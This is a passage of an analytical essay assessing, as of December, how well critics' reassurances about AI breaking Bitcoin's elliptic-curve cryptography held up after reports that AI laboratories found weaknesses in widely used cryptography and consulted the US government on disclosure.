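On 8 October, Lindell said there was no evidence that the hardness of elliptic curves had weakened. That was true of the public evidence, and nobody has suggested that he had access to any other. It is impossible to say whether it was also true of unpublished evidence. The phrase "in recent months", written on 5 December, could mean August or November. Reuters' sources said Anthropic had paused its cryptography research by the end of October, but they did not give an exact date or say what the company had found by then.

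In December there was still no published attack on ECDSA. 채 reports that a Bitcoin security consortium made that point after the government's warning, and Roberts found no evidence that anyone had cracked the encryption that secures Bitcoin. So Lindell's sentence was still true if it referred only to published results on elliptic curves.

The critics' argument had become a much weaker reason for calm. In October the best evidence that AI could damage real cryptography was the attack on HAWK, a young scheme that nobody used. By 5 December two companies had said that their models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, and the US and British governments had confirmed that such discoveries existed. The companies have some interest in making their models look powerful, but they also had reason to keep quiet, since the news could lead to the restrictions that the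 NSA is now considering. Governments with expert codebreakers would also have been hard to fool.

VandeHei goes further, reporting that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they "plausibly" could with enough computing power. This is too imprecise to be alarming, because "enough" could mean almost any amount, and even the ordinary method would break a Bitcoin key with unlimited computing power. The computing power could also be for finding a better method rather than running one, and "encryption" might not include signatures. Although the report is poor evidence about the security of any particular curve, it is good evidence that people inside the laboratories are worried.

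Lindell's argument held up less well. He claimed there was no logical basis for going from "amazing math" to danger for elliptic curves, but the three agencies took a very similar step. They wrote that new models could solve previously unsolved mathematical problems and that this ability had "real implications" for cryptographic systems. They were writing about cryptography in general, so this doesn't settle the matter for elliptic curves. But they had seen the kind of discoveries that Lindell thought many theorems gave no reason to expect.

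The "meaningful progress" that Rob Hamilton wanted to see before worrying had not appeared in public by December either. His test works only if somebody publishes that progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI have now said they will not publish their methods. A custodian who followed Hamilton's rule might therefore wait for evidence that those companies have decided to withhold.

Belshe and Zhao made the bolder claim that AI would not break Bitcoin's cryptography. No one has refuted it, but two months is too short a time to confirm it. The December announcements make such confidence harder to justify. Zhao's complaint that people worried about Bitcoin and forgot the rest of the internet is better supported, since Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about the cryptography that protects the internet and did not mention Bitcoin.

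Drake's timing is also unconfirmed. His worst case of "months" had not happened by early December, and officials saw no immediate threat. The companies' new deadlines fit his later window of 2027 to 2028, but they would also fit a danger that is a decade away for Bitcoin and much closer for something else.

### What silence was worth

The critics were most clearly wrong to treat a lack of public evidence as reassuring. Lucien Bourdon had taken comfort from the lack of credible published research against ECDSA. But Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and reported them to the government, telling the public only after the government had raised the alarm. Whatever the weaknesses are, anyone looking for news of them in the meantime would have found none and might have concluded that all was well.

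Drake, by contrast, had taken silence as a sign that the US government was suppressing results, and much of that general picture has turned out to be right. VandeHei reports that the laboratories and the administration had been talking privately since the summer, and likens NSA scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when.

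Drake's specific inference is still unproven. The New York Times dated the request for a pause to only some weeks before December, and the October date in Reuters' account concerns Anthropic, while the gap Drake noticed was in an OpenAI release. The summer talks might have influenced that release, but they might equally have concerned other work, since Anthropic was publishing attacks on HAWK and AES in July, apparently without anyone stopping it. Consultation is also different from censorship. Drake was right to suspect that the government was involved, but the missing papers were weak evidence for it.

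If the NSA gets the rules it is considering, outsiders will be able to infer even less from silence. So far the silence of academics has been reassuring. In the earlier example, it cut the chance that one of them had found a serious weakness in ECDSA from 5% to about 0.5%. If new restrictions lowered the chance that a discoverer would publish from 90% to 50%, the same silence would cut it only to about 2.6%. Limits on using commercial models to look for weaknesses would also reduce the number of academic discoveries, but they would not bind a foreign laboratory or a thief with their own model.
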